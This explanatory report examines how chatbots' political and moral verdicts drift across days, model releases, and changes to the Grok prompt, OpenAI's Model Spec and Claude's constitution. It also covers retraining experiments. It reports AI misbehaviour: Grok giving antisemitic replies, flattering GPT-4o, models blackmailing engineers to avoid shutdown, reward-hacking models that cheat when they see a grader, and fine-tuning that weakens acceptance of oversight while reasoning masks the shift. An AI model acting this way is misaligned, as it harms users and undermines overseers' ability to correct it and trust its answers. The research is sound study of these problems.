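Most of Mistral's change happened at once, and the daily averages clearly show the step on September 27. The drift measure makes the change look gradual because pairs of days further apart are more likely to span the migration. Only 1 of 29 pairs of consecutive days spans it, compared with 7 of 23 pairs seven days apart and every pair at least 16 days apart. Mistral's drift figure therefore rose from 0.67 to about 1.0 as the gap grew.

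### Five neutral days for Opus 5

On September 15, 16, 18, 19 and 21, Opus 5 gave noticeably more neutral scores at both effort settings. The table compares these days with the other four days before September 22 and also shows Mistral's change.

| Average | Mistral, before → after migration | Opus 5 High, other → neutral days | Opus 5 Max, other → neutral days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of action scores | 3.20 → 2.50 | 2.80 → 2.04 | 2.89 → 1.97 |
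| Confidence in action scores | 4.05 → 2.92 | 3.16 → 2.68 | 3.00 → 2.56 |
| Reform score | 3.80 → 3.16 | 3.80 → 3.47 | 3.85 → 3.08 |
| Confidence in reform scores | 3.74 → 2.72 | 2.88 → 2.29 | 2.67 → 2.19 |

Opus 5's action scores shrank slightly more than Mistral's. On the days it ran at Max effort, 14.3% of its scores were zero (about 57 of 400), compared with 2.5% on the other four days. Comments with words such as "uncertain" or "contested" became about twice as common. The comments did not get longer, and Opus reported the same knowledge cutoff all month, so the change was visible only in its judgments.

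Vasilyev compared all nine days before the release of Opus 5.5 on September 22 with the 21 days from then on. Testing only the five days would have proved little, since he had picked them because their scores looked unusual. Eleven of 12 measures differed at the 5% significance level, even though the earlier group included four ordinary days.

The release date doesn't depend on the scores, but Vasilyev had already seen them when he chose it as the dividing line, so the exact significance levels are probably too favourable. The size of the change and the way both settings moved together are more convincing. Over the month, the average sizes of their daily scores had a correlation of 0.93, which also suggests that the cause was something the two settings shared rather than the effort setting.

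Nobody outside Anthropic knows what that cause was. Vasilyev found no change to the published system prompt during the study. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) confirms this, since it lists versions from July 24, October 30 and November 9. But Anthropic's *System prompts* says the company publishes only one version of the core prompt for each current model, the one it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Anthropic may have changed an unpublished version in September.

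The July prompt already included instructions for Claude to be cautious about sharing opinions on contested political topics, and allowed it to decline one-word answers on them, according to Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026). If an unpublished version of the prompt emphasized these instructions more, it would naturally lead to more zeros, because a zero was the closest the format allowed to a refusal. This is a guess, and a temporary change of model or safety filter could have had the same effect.

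### How robust the judgments are

Vasilyev concludes that the judgments are reasonably stable across chatbots and days, despite the changes in the services. This fairly describes whether the chatbots approved of an action and how they ranked the administrations. The averages suggest that the three changes mostly made scores milder rather than turning approval into disapproval.

It is less accurate for the size of the effects the chatbots predicted and for their confidence. Four of the five configurations, all except Gemini, changed detectably within 30 days. Mistral's confidence fell by more than a quarter. Someone who used its scores to decide which of two good policies to support could have chosen differently after September 27, even though both scores remained positive.

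The low drift figures at 25 days also capture little of the temporary changes, because they compare only September 13–17 with October 8–12. This comparison excludes all six days on which Sonnet reported an August cutoff and three of the five neutral days for Opus.

The prompt probably made the chatbots agree more than they would have otherwise. Vasilyev used a single English wording for the prompt and for the description of each action. He named the administration responsible for every action and didn't test whether the name affected the score. Some of the descriptions also contain an assessment, such as "downplaying of the virus" for the first Trump administration's response to the pandemic. According to the prompt, the 2021 vaccination campaign saved several hundred thousand American lives, and the scale assigns +5 to about 250,000 lives or more, so a chatbot could get the score by comparing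 the two numbers.

Users who described these policies in their own words would probably have seen more disagreement, since retelling a story changed many verdicts in Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study of personal conflicts.

### Asking more than one chatbot on more than one day

Vasilyev advises checking any important judgment with more than one chatbot and on more than one day. A person who asked Mistral on September 20 and again on October 1 would probably have noticed the drop in confidence. One who compared Mistral with other chatbots before the migration would have seen that its scores were unusually far from theirs.

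The advice works less well if the second opinion comes too soon or from the same company. Opus 5 was unusually neutral on both September 15 and September 16, so asking again the next day would have produced another unusually neutral answer. Comparing its two effort settings would not have helped, because both had changed. Even Sonnet 5 was a doubtful check, since it reported an August cutoff on three of the five neutral days. A chatbot from another company, asked a week or more later, would have been a better choice.

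Few people will ask a chatbot the same question in the same words on several days. Those who do can't easily tell drift from noise with two or three answers, and if the answers disagree, they won't know which to trust. The Carnegie article *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) recommends asking models daily or weekly, and argues for continuous monitoring to inform policymakers and the public. Such monitoring could detect changes like the one in Opus 5, which Vasilyev found by comparing hundreds of scores a day.

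### Why agreement is not correctness

Agreement among several chatbots is good evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose three chatbots each judge correctly 80% of the time whether a policy does more good than harm. The majority is right about 90% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 80% of the time, the same as one chatbot alone, if they always make the same mistakes.

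Vasilyev acknowledges that models trained on similar data may share errors. Three of his five configurations came from Anthropic, and two of those used the same model. Opus 5 also helped select the actions and reforms, so its judgments of importance influenced the questions all the chatbots answered.

Chatbots make many errors on political topics where people can check the answers. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error. People cannot check Vasilyev's scores this way, because the chatbots had to judge the most recent action on his list, from January 2026, over a 50-year period that ends in 2076.

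After Mistral migrated to a new system, the average distance between its action scores and those of the other chatbots fell by 40%. This closer agreement made its judgments better only if the other chatbots were right.

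## Changes to written instructions at xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic

Vasilyev could only guess why Opus 5 turned neutral for five days in September, because Anthropic published no new instructions for it that month. Developers sometimes publish what they change. xAI has put the system prompts of its chatbot Grok online, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents about how they want their models to behave. Anyone can compare the old wording with the new and then look at the answers, but it is much harder to show that the new wording caused the new answers.

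### Grok's new prompt in July 2025

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, makes Grok, which replies publicly on his social network X when users tag it. Over the weekend of July 5–6, 2025, xAI changed Grok's published system prompt. One new instruction was to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to mention this to the user, according to an opinion column on MS NOW. Another was not to avoid politically incorrect claims if Grok could support them. Musk had already announced that Grok was much improved and that users would notice.

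That weekend a user asked what might spoil films for some viewers, and Grok blamed propaganda and "anti-white stereotypes" in Hollywood. When the user asked whether a particular group was behind this, Grok said yes and named Jewish executives. NBC News found that Grok had criticized "antisemitic myths" about Jewish control of Hollywood before the update. In another reply after the update, since deleted, Grok wrote approvingly of how Hitler would deal with "anti-white hate".

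This is weak evidence compared with a controlled comparison, because nobody had asked both versions the same question many times. The user's second question was leading, and reporters picked the replies because they were shocking. MS NOW also notes that Grok's answers to the same prompt vary and that xAI may have made other changes privately. Still, antisemitic replies appeared in several separate threads within days, which is hard to explain as random variation between answers.

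xAI deleted the line about politically incorrect claims on July 8. When it apologized on July 12, it blamed neither that line nor the underlying model. Its explanation was an update to other code, live for about 16 hours from late on July 7, that had brought back old instructions and made Grok echo extremist posts on X. This could account for replies on July 8, but not for the Hollywood exchange, which took place before the 16 hours began. The published prompt is a possible cause of that exchange, and so is whatever else lay behind Musk's announcement.

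If the line about media bias was responsible, its effect went far beyond its wording, which doesn't mention Jews or Hollywood. Someone reading the published prompt would have had no reason to expect these answers. The effects of retraining can also spread beyond its target, as later experiments show.

### Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 on abortion

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) reports a better-controlled comparison, which used the same scripted conversations with Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. Each simulated user had one of five randomly assigned political identities, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and revealed it over seven messages by talking about abortion without naming a party. The user then asked "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer, whatever Grok had replied.

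Timoneda collected three answers from each of 50 conversations per identity, for a total of 750 answers from each release. GPT-5.5 judged whether each answer took a position. Laying out both sides without endorsing either counted as a refusal. GPT-5.5 then scored the positions from 0 (abortion should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

| User's identity | Grok 3: positions taken, of 150 | Grok 3: average | Grok 4.3: positions taken, of 150 | Grok 4.3: average |
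|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 34 | 9.24 | 44 | 4.41 |
| Moderately liberal | 44 | 5.05 | 22 | 5.05 |
| Undecided | 0 | – | 10 | 3.30 |
| Moderately conservative | 20 | 1.90 | 50 | 3.58 |
| Strongly conservative | 2 | 0.00 | 24 | 0.83 |

Grok 3 took a position in 13% of its answers and Grok 4.3 in 20%. When Grok 3 took a position, it tended to agree with the user. It told strongly liberal users that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases and moderately conservative users that it should be illegal in most. Grok 4.3 still tended to agree with conservatives, but it gave strongly liberal users an answer slightly more restrictive than the midpoint. It also argued against them while they were still describing their views, which no model from the other five companies in the study did.

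Grok 3 took a position more often with liberals (78 of 300 answers) than with conservatives (22 of 300). Grok 4.3 took one in 66 of 300 answers to liberals and 74 of 300 to conservatives.

After users pressed a second time, Grok 3 took a position in 84 of 250 conversations and Grok 4.3 in 82. But Grok 3 answered 62 of the 100 liberals and 22 of the 100 conservatives, while Grok 4.3 answered 30 and 47. A study that counted only refusals at the end of the conversation would have found almost no change between the releases, while one that stopped after the first question would have found that the share of users who got an answer rose from about 1% to about 13%.

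### Why the average barely moved

Many studies of political bias score a refusal as neutral, here a 5. If s is the share of answers that take a position and m is the average of those positions, the overall average is

5 + s(m − 5)

Grok 3 took a position in 13.3% of its answers, and those answers averaged 5.74. Grok 4.3 took a position in 20%, and those averaged 3.58. That average fell by more than 2 points, but the overall average fell by less than 0.4, from 5.10 to 4.72, because at least 80% of each version's answers were refusals, which counted as 5. Grok 3's average of 5.74 was also misleading, since it combined very liberal and very conservative answers.

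Part of the shift in m comes from the change in who got an answer. If Grok 4.3 had answered each group as often as it did but had given the same average answers as Grok 3, m would have been about 4.4, leaving out the undecided users, whom Grok 3 never answered. That is more than half of the way from 5.7 to the actual figure of 3.6. With Grok 4.3, more conservatives got an answer, and strongly liberal users no longer heard their own view. The answers conservatives got were no more conservative than Grok 3's, and those given to moderate conservatives were noticeably milder.

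Timoneda registered his plan in advance for the July conversations but not for the February ones, which came from an archive that predates the main study. The archive has no conversations in which the user revealed nothing, so it doesn't show how Grok 3 would have answered such users. The average for strongly conservative users of Grok 3 is based on two answers. A single model judged everything, though it was the same model for both releases. These weaknesses do little to weaken the main result, because shifts from 62 to 30 and from 22 to 47 in 100 conversations are far too large to be chance.

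An edit to the prompt of the chatbot on X probably didn't cause the shift, because Timoneda used xAI's API, where that prompt normally doesn't apply. The shift fits Musk's stated wish for a less "woke" chatbot, and Timoneda cites earlier research in which Grok's answers to a fixed set of questions had moved to the right by 2025. But he can't tell whether xAI intended this change or whether it was a side effect of other training. Nobody can fill the gaps in the February data, because Grok 3 is no longer available.

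### Two questions under OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's counterpart to a published prompt is the Model Spec, a much longer document that describes how the company wants all its models to behave. OpenAI uses it to guide training and to inform the public. Readers can compare how its successive versions treat the same question.

In the first version of its Model Spec, from May 2024, OpenAI (2024) wrote that the assistant "should not have personal opinions" on questions such as "Should euthanasia be legal?" The assistant was to describe the significant views, give the strongest reasoning for each, and explain how much support each had. In a comment reproduced by Virtualization Review (2024), OpenAI said it expected this principle to be its most contentious, since people disagree about what is "objective and true".

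OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in its February 12 version, added euthanasia as an example of a question that a model should generally answer by presenting laws, social norms and cultural perspectives "without taking a stance". But if a user asks whether slavery should be legal or genocide is justified, the model should clearly state that these are wrong. The 2024 clause on objectivity had no such exception. The required answer on euthanasia stayed about the same, but OpenAI replaced general neutrality on slavery with a fixed verdict. This probably changed few actual answers, since a model was unlikely to have stayed neutral on slavery before.

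On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and what it calls faithfulness to human intent (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The requirement to approach questions objectively remains, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). So a user who asks about euthanasia should presumably still get both sides.

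The rule changed more for a user who writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind." The 2024 version had a section called "Don't try to change anyone's mind", which stated the aim "to inform, not influence". It also required the model to present views from anywhere on the spectrum if a user asked. A model could have followed the first instruction and declined to persuade the user, or followed the second and argued for taxes.

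The February 2025 version settled this by including the request as an example. The approved reply argues for taxes. Replying that the user is entitled to an opinion and that the model isn't there to convince anyone counts as a violation, though that reply was defensible in 2024. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI presented the revision as a commitment to intellectual freedom. A new section of the revised version treats refusing to discuss a polarizing topic as a way of taking sides. Under the October 2026 rules, users can still explicitly ask for a particular perspective, so the model should presumably still argue for taxes.

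One sentence, unchanged between the 2024 and 2025 versions, says that when a user presses the model to pick a side, it should point out that its answer doesn't necessarily reflect its developer's view. In the example that follows this sentence in the 2025 version, the user insists on a side in an unspecified debate, and the model flips an imaginary coin and answers yes. If a model behaved this way, researchers who forced a yes or no on contested questions would get verdicts that were random by design, and repeating the question would only measure the odds of the coin flip.

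The objectivity rule is also a default that companies can override. Under the 2025 version, a company that builds a product on an OpenAI model can instruct it to oppose affirmative action. If a user then asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, it should answer no instead of presenting both sides. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. Two products with the same weights can therefore give different verdicts while both follow the Model Spec.

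### A rule for users whose politics the model has guessed

Timoneda found no rule in the December 2025 Model Spec or Anthropic's November 2025 post on political even-handedness for how a model should treat a user whose politics it had inferred. In his measurements, GPT-5.5's average answer on abortion was 8.40 for strongly liberal users and 4.82 for strongly conservative ones.

The October 2026 revision says that developers and users may explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not infer one from what it thinks the person wants to hear, Infobae reports. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, compared the new text with the previous version and reprinted one of the examples, in which a user who said "I'm a committed Democrat" in an earlier conversation now asks about a Supreme Court decision on the powers of government agencies. The good answer reports what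 supporters and critics say, while the bad one complains about the court's conservative majority.

In February 2025, OpenAI had already written that a model should not change its stance on an objective question just to agree with the user. The revision extends this rule to the slant a model gives political news, and to cases where the user stated their politics in another conversation.

Mowshowitz mainly criticizes many of the new examples for being too easy. Almost any rule would give the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do when principles conflict. The Democrat example arguably has this weakness, since it would be harder to say what objectivity requires if the user had asked whether the decision was right. Rerunning Timoneda's scripts on a model that OpenAI has trained on the new rule could show whether the rule works.

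### Claude's constitution, 2023 and 2026

Anthropic calls its document a constitution. The 2023 version was mostly a list of short principles, some adapted from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. During training, a model compared two answers and chose the one that better fit a given principle. The version Anthropic published on January 22, 2026 is a long essay that explains the company's reasons and describes the character it hopes Claude will have.

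The two versions differ on whether Claude should have a view on euthanasia. One of the 2023 principles favoured answers that did not imply that the AI had opinions. Under the 2026 constitution, Claude should by default give balanced information on contested questions and not volunteer its own opinion. If asked, it may politely decline to share its opinion while acknowledging that it has one. A researcher who recorded only yes, no and refusal would not distinguish this reply from a refusal that avoided implying Claude had an opinion.

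thezvi describes OpenAI's document as a set of rules for action and Anthropic's as an account of character and virtue, and thinks the October revision widened the difference. OpenAI defends its approach in OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), where it argues for an order of whose instructions take priority over letting models act on their own view of what is good. The difference affects how easily outsiders can check a verdict. Anyone can see whether a reply to the tax question argues for taxes. Whether a reply shows good character is more open to interpretation, so a new version of Claude has more room to answer differently without any change in the text.

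OpenAI's and Anthropic's stated aims are a poor guide to how their models behave. Both companies say they want political neutrality, but GPT-5.5 took a position in 93% of its answers on abortion and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%. Claude took a position more often with strongly conservative users, in 48 of 139 answers (35%), than with everyone else (about 3%). Its positions were mostly moderate, so the difference between the two groups was more in how often Claude took a position than in which position it took.

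### Did the rule change, or did the model?

A new version of a model may give a different verdict because the developer changed the rule. Going by the written instructions, the tax question is an example. The new version may also interpret an unchanged rule differently, or it may not follow the rule.

Two versions of a model can interpret the same rules differently because the rules require judgment. Under the February 2025 Model Spec, a model should stay neutral on contested moral questions but condemn fundamental violations of human rights, so it has to decide which kind of question it is answering. If one version treated abortion as contested and the next treated a ban as a violation of women's rights, the verdict would change even if the document did not.

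OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed more than 1,000 people about how models should behave, and it offers some evidence of where interpretation matters. OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking rank replies according to the Model Spec and compared its rankings with people's preferences. They agreed about 80% of the time. OpenAI reports that the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. In these cases, people may have disagreed with the rules themselves, or GPT-5 Thinking may have read the rules differently from how people would, and the agreement rate can't distinguish between these explanations.

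The clearest failure to follow a rule came in April 2025, when OpenAI released a GPT-4o update and then withdrew it because it made the model too flattering. The Model Spec had included a section titled "Don't be sycophantic" since February. That section had not changed, and nobody at OpenAI claimed that it could reasonably be read to allow flattery.

GPT-5.5's answers on abortion are harder to classify. When users revealed nothing about themselves, it took a position in 98% of its first replies, without being pressed. The average was 6.79, on the side of keeping abortion legal. That looks like a violation of the February 2025 rule on contested moral questions. But the model may have treated abortion as a matter of rights, and OpenAI had revised the document several times before Timoneda ran his test.

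One possible test is to show the model its own reply and the rule, then ask whether the reply complies. If the model recognizes a violation, it can apply the rule when judging but doesn't follow it when answering. If it approves a reply that most human readers would reject, it probably interprets the rule differently than they do. The test requires many replies and the same judge for both versions.

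*SpecEval* (2025) tests whether models follow their developers' published rules. OpenAI released its own test suite in March 2026, and Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, present it as a measure of how well models follow the Model Spec. They describe the Spec as a "north star" that OpenAI keeps moving its systems towards. Running such a suite on successive versions of a model, with the rules held fixed, would separate changes in the model from changes in the rules. This is impossible for older cases. When GPT-4 stopped answering most opinion questions in June 2023, OpenAI had not yet published a Model Spec, so outsiders had no rule to compare its behaviour with.

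### What a changelog leaves out

OpenAI keeps dated versions of the Model Spec online and summarizes the changes in a public log. Anyone can still read the February 2025 rule on euthanasia word for word, whereas nobody outside the company can rerun a retired model with closed weights. OpenAI published the first version in May 2024 and revisions in February, April, October and December 2025 and in August and October 2026, though this list may not be complete.

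The summaries leave out some changes. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it would not write a blog post about every update, and its note on the August 2026 version lists several changes and then mentions "a few other small changes and copy edits". Even a small edit can matter. For example, if OpenAI deleted the word "generally" from the rule that a model should generally take no stance on euthanasia, the rule would no longer allow exceptions. A reader would have to compare the full texts to find such an edit.

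OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) opens with the same three goals in its April 11 and October 27 versions, although the company announced changes to the rules between those dates in response to its survey. Comparing only the introductions would therefore not be enough to find changes between versions.

A log also contains the developer's description of each change. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it had retired most of its detailed style guidance. The material it cut back included whole sections on loving humanity and being curious, and thezvi objects that loving humanity is not style. It is not known whether the cuts affect moral verdicts, but a reader who trusted the label "style guidance" would not have thought to check.

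A new version can also change who may alter a rule. In the 2024 version, some rules stood outside the order of priority among OpenAI, developers and users. The February 2025 version put every rule inside that order. As thezvi points out in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, whoever holds the top level can therefore change the others. In practice, OpenAI holds that level. The February 2025 rules also forbid models to reveal system messages or OpenAI's non-public policies, so a verdict could change because of an instruction that never appears in any log.

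The log doesn't record when a new rule reaches a particular model. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI also replaced GPT-6 Luna in the free version of ChatGPT. OpenAI said at the time that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec and that it was still exploring ways to train them on it, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. If a user got a different moral verdict in early November, the Luna update alone could have caused the change.

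Developers can't fill all of these gaps even if they want to. In a 2024 comment that Willison quoted, Ted Sanders of OpenAI explained why the company's release notes didn't describe how each model differed from the last. He wrote that training "can be more discovery than invention" and that OpenAI often didn't know exactly what the result would be.

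## Experiments on what retraining changes beyond its target

If OpenAI often doesn't know exactly what a training run will produce, outsiders are unlikely to learn from its release notes why a verdict changed. Researchers can avoid this problem by retraining a model themselves. They choose the training data, keep the old version, and ask both versions questions unrelated to the data. Any difference beyond noise then comes from the training.

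### Why training on one topic reaches others

A model uses largely the same weights to answer medical and moral questions, so changing them to improve its medical answers can also shift its moral ones.

Let L be the model's error on a set of medical examples, and let f measure how strongly it leans towards yes on some other question. For each weight, ∇L records how much the error rises when that weight rises slightly, and ∇f records the same for the lean. A simple training step changes the weights by −η∇L, where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The lean towards yes then changes by about

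−η (∇f · ∇L)

The dot means multiplying the two numbers for each weight and adding up the results. If the sum is near zero, the step hardly changes the model's lean on the other question. Otherwise the lean shifts, in a direction nobody chose. A training run has many such steps and people ask a great many questions, so in practice developers test the model to find out which leans have shifted.

In the best-known demonstration, Betley, Evans and colleagues fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a narrow set of examples) to write code with security holes. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humanity. The same code had little effect when the examples presented it as serving an educational purpose. Their evaluation used eight questions. Kaplan thinks so few questions can be informative when researchers pool results from many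 models, but are usually too few to measure one change in one model.

### Kaplan's doses and questions

Kaplan measured how much harmful training data it takes to produce a detectable shift. He started with 6,000 medical questions, each with a correct answer and a subtly harmful one. He made training sets in which the share of harmful answers ranged from 0% to 100%, keeping the questions and the amount of training the same. He trained two small open-weight models on these sets: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning stage.

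He tested the results with three sets of prompts. The self-interest questions are about whether the model would turn down resources, access or influence that its task doesn't require. The oversight questions are about whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each of these two sets has 30 questions in six wordings. The third set is 35 clearly harmful requests that the model should refuse, taken from HarmBench, a standard safety test.

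Another model, Llama-3.3-70B, classified the replies. When it classified 600 of them a second time, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. Most of the noise came from the models under test, so asking more questions would have improved the precision much more than using a better classifier.

Kaplan defines the smallest detectable shift as the shift his test would detect 80% of the time at the 5% significance level. This is 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80% detection rate). The smallest detectable shift on self-interest was about 3 percentage points for Qwen with reasoning on, 6.5 to 8 with reasoning off, and 8 to 11 for Llama. On the harmful requests it was 11 to 23 points.

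The detectable shifts differ largely because answers vary less when a model nearly always gives the same one. Qwen with reasoning gave the desired self-interest answer about 95% of the time, and Llama about 63%. Llama's standard deviation is therefore √(0.63 × 0.37) / √(0.95 × 0.05), or about 2.2, times Qwen's, which alone more than doubles the shift needed for detection. Halving the detectable shift would take four times as many questions.

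### Qwen with reasoning on and off

The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of desired self-interest answers compared with a version that Kaplan trained only on correct medical answers. The last two columns show how often Qwen gave harmful advice on 240 medical questions not in its training set.

| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama | Harmful medical advice, Qwen, reasoning on | Harmful medical advice, Qwen, reasoning off |
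|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 7% | 54% |

With reasoning on, Qwen's answers showed no detectable shift until 90% of the training data was harmful. With reasoning off, answers from the same weights shifted steadily as the harmful share rose. The shift at 25% harmful data could be chance, but the larger shifts could not. At 75%, self-interest answers had moved by 30 points with reasoning off, which anyone who tested only with reasoning on would have missed.

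Reasoning even suppressed the behaviour the training had taught directly. At 75%, Qwen gave harmful medical advice in 42% of its answers with reasoning off and in 2% with it on. The true figures are higher, because the classifier detected only 77% of answers known to be harmful. Dividing by 0.77 raises the 54% in the bottom row to about 70%.

Kaplan also measured Qwen's internal activations, using a published method that tracks traits such as power-seeking. At 75% harmful data, the power-seeking measure had moved 71% of the way to its value at 100%, in line with the answers given without reasoning. But training on correct medical advice alone shifted the measure about twice as much as the further shift from harmful answers, and the model's self-interest answers got no worse. Someone with full access to the weights could therefore detect a change in the model but misjudge whether its answers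 had changed.

### How reasoning hid the change

A small amount of reasoning removed most of the shift. Kaplan limited how many tokens of reasoning the 75% version of Qwen could write before it answered. The shift was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points with a limit of 256 tokens, which is a paragraph or two. In most of the 256-token runs, Qwen reached the limit before it had finished reasoning. Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens made no further difference.

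Kaplan checked the end of the reasoning behind 349 answers from the 75% version of Qwen and found only 6 cases where the model reasoned its way to a selfish conclusion and then wrote an acceptable answer. The check is coarse, since the classifier had been validated on answers rather than on reasoning, but the reasoning seems to have been about as acceptable as the answers.

Kaplan then replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler, either rows of dots or one repeated sentence. The shift was 23 points with no reasoning, 15 with filler and 5 with Qwen's own reasoning. The effect of the filler is uncertain, because he could rule out chance in only one of his four comparisons between filler and no reasoning. If the effect is real, simply having text between the question and the answer hides part of the shift.

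Kaplan suggests that this is because his training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how Qwen answers directly. Reasoning may also restore the effect of Qwen's original safety training. Kaplan has not tested the first explanation, which he could do by retraining Qwen on the same answers with reasoning included. That explanation matters for commercial models because a developer that trains on full reasoning might produce a shift that appears both when the model answers directly and when it reasons first.

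### What a test in one setting misses

Suppose a developer retrains a model in March, and a monitoring group that tests it only with reasoning on finds no change. In June the developer shortens the reasoning to save money, and the model's answers shift. The March training caused the shift and the new setting only exposed it, but the group would probably blame the setting. Developers change these settings, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.2 Thinking in January 2026.

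Commercial models' verdicts don't normally differ much with reasoning on and off. In Madur's comparison, light reasoning changed the majority verdict on only 1–9% of moral scenarios. A monitor could record this gap at each release and treat a sudden increase as a warning, even if the answers with reasoning look the same as before. This only works for products that let users turn reasoning off.

In his own test of prompts, Kaplan left Qwen unretrained and put 100 harmful medical exchanges into the conversation before each question, written as if Qwen had given the answers. Qwen's self-interest answers stayed within 1 point of those it gave after 100 correct exchanges. This test has the same limitation, because he ran it only with reasoning on, which might have hidden an effect of the harmful examples. Those examples did make Qwen use up its token allowance before answering 55 of 790 questions,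 compared with none after the correct examples.

An overall score can also hide a shift in one disposition. In a preliminary run on seven dispositions, training Qwen on harmful answers lowered its combined score by 2.6 points, well within the noise, but lowered its self-interest score by about 18 points.

### Side effects of correct data

No developer would knowingly train a chatbot on medical answers of which 75% are harmful, so these doses are a poor guide to the size of side effects in ordinary updates. Training on only correct answers is a better guide. It lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests by 31 percentage points in Qwen with reasoning off and by 19 points in Llama, compared with the unmodified models. With reasoning on, Qwen's drop was 9 points, which could be chance.

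Kaplan had not planned these comparisons and had only 35 requests, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain, but he cites earlier work by Qi and colleagues that also found weaker refusals after harmless training. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on good medical advice could make it more willing to help with a crime, and testing its medical answers would not reveal the change.

Retraining can also have good side effects. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that OpenAI mixed a small share of conversations designed to teach traits such as truthfulness and fairness into a model's training. The model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks. If the training had no effect, about half would improve by chance. Improvement on 44 would be very unlikely if the benchmark results were unrelated to one another, but they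 were probably related to some extent. Training on health conversations alone also improved results on tests of deception. Retraining a model to handle health questions better, as OpenAI did with GPT-5 Instant in October 2025, may therefore also change its answers on other subjects.

### Training that stays where it was put

Developers often have the opposite problem, in which training fixes little beyond the cases it covers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional scenarios in which Claude could reach a goal by doing something clearly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests.

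The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well, but this lowered the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. When the AI's answers also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and training on nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%. However, training on scenarios so close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a broader automated audit.

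Training on a different set of examples had effects that generalized further. In these examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, so Claude itself is never tempted. This training lowered the rate on the original tests to about 1% with one twenty-eighth as much data, and the resulting model also did best on the audit. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, the rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training.

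Training a model on scenarios similar to a test therefore makes the test less informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in them, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. The same could happen with a moral verdict. If a developer notices that a model answers the footbridge dilemma badly and trains it on a thousand variants, its answer to the published version will look fixed, but it may still give the same kind of answer as before to a question about a lifeboat.

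Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on documents about Claude's constitution answered "what does Claude think" differently from "what do you think". The difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says Anthropic needs interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, partly to predict such effects before it trains a model. He also sees a growing need to trace the causes of unwanted behaviour, since Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions.

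The effects of harmful training can also stay confined to situations like those in training. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude on flawed, automatically graded tasks that rewarded cheating. The model cheated on other graded tasks but still refused to help an ordinary user plan a terrorist attack. It could be induced to help when Anthropic told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible.

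This is a problem for anyone who tracks verdicts with a fixed questionnaire, because a questionnaire looks like a test. Two AI judges rated how likely Kaplan's questions were to come from a test, and the average was 6 out of 7. Answers to the self-interest questions that looked most like tests didn't shift more than answers to the others, so the resemblance probably didn't distort his results. It could distort results for a model like the one Anthropic trained to cheat.

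Removing bad examples from the training data doesn't reliably remove the bad behaviour. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) traced blackmail and confusion about dates in a version of Google's Gemini largely to the model that had written its training answers. For some small sets of prompts, deleting the prompts from the training data left the behaviour in place, but having a different model write the answers removed it.

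### From dispositions to contested questions

Kaplan wrote questions whose right answers no reasonable reviewer would dispute, which excludes euthanasia, abortion and most questions about tax. A shift in his results therefore means that the model got worse, while a shift on euthanasia might only mean that it moved from one defensible view to another. His experiments show that narrow training can change a model's answers to unrelated questions, but they don't measure how much an ordinary update changes its answers to contested ones.

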